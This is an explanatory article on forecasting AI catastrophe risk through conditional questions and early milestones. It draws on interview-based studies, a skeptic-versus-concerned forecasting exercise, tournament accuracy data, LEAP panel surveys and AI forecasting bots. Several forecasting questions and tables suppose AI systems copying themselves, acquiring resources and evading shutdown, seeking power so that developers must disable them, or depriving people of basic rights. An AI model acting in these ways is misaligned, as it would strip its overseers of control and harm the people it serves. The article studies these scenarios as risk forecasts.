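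The answers form a conditional tree, in which each branch multiplies the probability of the final outcome by some factor. In an invented medical example, a person starts with a 10% chance of infection. Vaccination halves it to 5%, and known exposure then multiplies that by 3.5, raising it to 17.5%.

McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of extinction. The study ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much the answer should change a forecaster's belief on average, so an event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen ranks low.

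The scale runs from 0% for a useless question to 100% for being told whether the final outcome happens. It measures how much of a forecaster's uncertainty the answer should remove, where the uncertainty of a probability *p* is

−*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice sees a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if AI does this and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. Learning the answer would remove only about 2% of her uncertainty about a catastrophe. Few of the questions in either study removed more.

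| Question | Source | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes, movement or other basic rights | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | Interviews | 1.37% |
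| Success in aligning superhuman AI | Forecasting platform | 0.28% |
| An AI passes a demanding Turing test | Forecasting platform | 0.27% |
| Machine intelligence reaches parity with humans | Forecasting platform | 0.14% |

The question in the last row is close to the usual AGI question, and these superforecasters found it almost uninformative about extinction. An economic milestone was 12 times as informative but still removed less than 2% of their uncertainty.

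McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their 75 questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 40. The comparison was a little unfair, because people on forecasting platforms usually write questions about things that interest them for their own sake. The 13 had also passed a filter, so they may be better than the rest of the 75.

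The ratings come from eight people, who made some of their forecasts in under a minute. They were fairly skeptical about AI risk, while most of the experts interviewed put the chance of extinction above 10%. When the two groups valued different questions, it is impossible to tell whether this was because of their views on risk, their training or their skill at forecasting. The method also takes a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully worded questions for a single topic.

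### Twenty-two people look for a reason to change their minds

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The two sides read background material, debated online and on video calls, and searched together for events by 2030 that would change their forecasts of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization) by 2100. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

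The search produced about 250 ideas. From these, the researchers asked everyone 33 questions meant to take ten minutes each and four meant to take about an hour each. The table shows the median answers for five events.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
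| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

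(Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't average out exactly.)

The question in the first row covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list and the Millennium Prize Problems. AI only had to supply the key pieces of a solution, so the question should resolve "yes" after the proofs of 2026. Yet neither group had expected a solution to change its view of the risk much, and the concerned group's median risk estimate was slightly lower with a solution than without one. The skeptics had also thought a solution twice as likely as the concerned group did. The proofs therefore don't vindicate the people most worried about AI, at least by the standards both sides set in advance.

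Many participants also saw little connection between fast economic growth and catastrophe, and they did not consider 4% growth remarkable for the United States. Some thought growth could suggest either higher or lower risk, since it might mean that AI was powerful or that people controlled it well enough to make money from it.

Learning the answer to the question about copying and evading shutdown should narrow the disagreement between the two sides the most. For the median pair of opponents, it should reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. By the end of the project, the concerned group's median forecast had fallen from 25% to 20% and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, but three of the six people who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the political reaction to GPT-4.

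The skeptics hardly moved partly because of arithmetic. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or above, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. The more important reason is that both sides thought AI would probably surpass people in most mental work, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the skeptics expected this in 2450. Economists also disagree more about AI's effects than about how fast it will progress.

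Each side's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds, which is not really a milestone in AI. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants weren't simply deferring to their friends. Participants probably assumed that if people they trusted became more or less worried, something convincing must have happened.

There is good reason to doubt that people can predict their own reactions. The concerned group estimated the risk if AI caused a disaster and then a much larger one within three years. Their median was 37% when they had ten minutes to answer and 17% when they had an hour, so the same event went from a reason for more worry to a reason for less. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, yet several cited politics as their reason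 for lowering their forecasts during the project.

### What a good short-run record is worth

Another way to use early milestones is to see who forecast them correctly and trust those people's forecasts of later ones. This approach could first be tested on XPT, the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, once 38 of its questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* divided participants into four groups by their accuracy and compared the groups' forecasts of risks by 2100. The correlations between participants' accuracy and how likely they thought each risk was were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

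Experts did better than superforecasters on the four AI benchmarks, but four related results are a weak basis for trusting anyone's forecasts about 2100. Those forecasts include the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100, for which the median was 3% among XPT's AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more, so they did not underestimate AI because of a general pessimism about technology. A forecaster who responded to the error on AI by expecting more of every technology would have done even worse on hydrogen and carbon capture.

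The test had little chance of finding a correlation, because XPT's most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. It also covered only three years. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

Individual forecasters also did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors both assumptions. The median of everyone's forecasts was perhaps slightly better than assuming no change, but no better than extending the trend. A milestone that arrives on trend is therefore no reason to revise a forecast that already followed the trend. One that arrives well ahead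 of the trend may be a reason to revise it, but extending the trend in one measure doesn't show how far another will move.

### Tasks that are easy to check

A forecaster needs clearly described tasks and a way to tell whether AI has succeeded at them. Developers need the same things to train a model by reinforcement learning. Good forecasting questions therefore overrepresent the tasks that AI learns fastest, a selection effect that Cotra notes in the ten predictions for 2026.

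Milestones that are easy to specify and check can greatly overstate AI progress. Suppose 100 abilities matter and only 20 are easy to specify and check. If AI has 16 of those 20 and 20 of the other 80, a list of only the easily checked abilities would put it at 80%, even though it has 36% of the abilities that matter.

Mathematics provides a real example. A program can check a proof but not whether an explanation is clear. For that reason, Cotra's prediction about a journal paper remained ambiguous even after AI had proved new theorems. A forecaster who had used "prove a new theorem" as a stand-in for "publish a good paper" would have seen AI reach the stand-in first, by an unknown margin.

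However, the selection effect explains only why AI completes listed tasks before unlisted ones, not why it completes them sooner than Cotra predicted, since Cotra knew what the tasks were when assigning the probabilities. Early completion is still evidence that AI is progressing faster than expected. That evidence is strong for other checkable tasks and much weaker for the rest, where AI could also be progressing faster or could be falling further behind.

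Politics and culture are even further from anything a program can check. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reasoned, then act as agents. The essay also predicted a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological camps, and neither happened as described. One essay can't establish a rule, though *AI 2027* was also wrong about politics when it predicted that China would merge its AI projects. Nardo's explanation is that people could forecast capabilities by extending straight lines on a logarithmic chart, but there is no such line for how voters will react to job losses.

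### How far LEAP's panelists moved

LEAP has some evidence of how much forecasters update. It asked panelists in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (technology of the century), agriculture at 9 (technology of the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10.

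| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | 0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | 0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | 0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to the average expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports the level that each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century."

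These changes are modest for a nine-month period in which AI had already reached the panel's 2030 forecast on LiveCodeBench Pro. Individual answers were also unsteady, with 15% of participants moving up more than one level and 11% moving down more than one. But a small change is defensible because the scale measures effects on society, which depend on how widely AI is used as well as what it can do. The survey can't show which events changed people's answers, and it closed months before that fall's proofs.

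### Conditional forecasts from AI

People find conditional questions tiring and confusing, so it would help if AI could answer them. On ordinary questions, AI is now roughly level with the best humans. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a gap that chance could easily produce. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he considers them close.

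This skill may not carry over to conditional questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year ago and found it significantly worse at them, apparently because the models didn't fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement and think AI still trails top superforecasters on these questions. Better measurements should arrive within a few months.

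The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes conditional forecasts made by AI. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading models predict, six months ahead, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. They also estimate the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, given different scores. In September their median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.47%. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimate rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%. Anyone can check the predicted score in March 2027, but nothing that happens then will show whether 1.42 was the right factor.

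To get around this problem, the institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and play on many times to see how often the later event follows with and without the change. This lets them separate causes from mere signs, which real history never allows. A model that forecasts Freeciv well may still be poor at forecasting AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.
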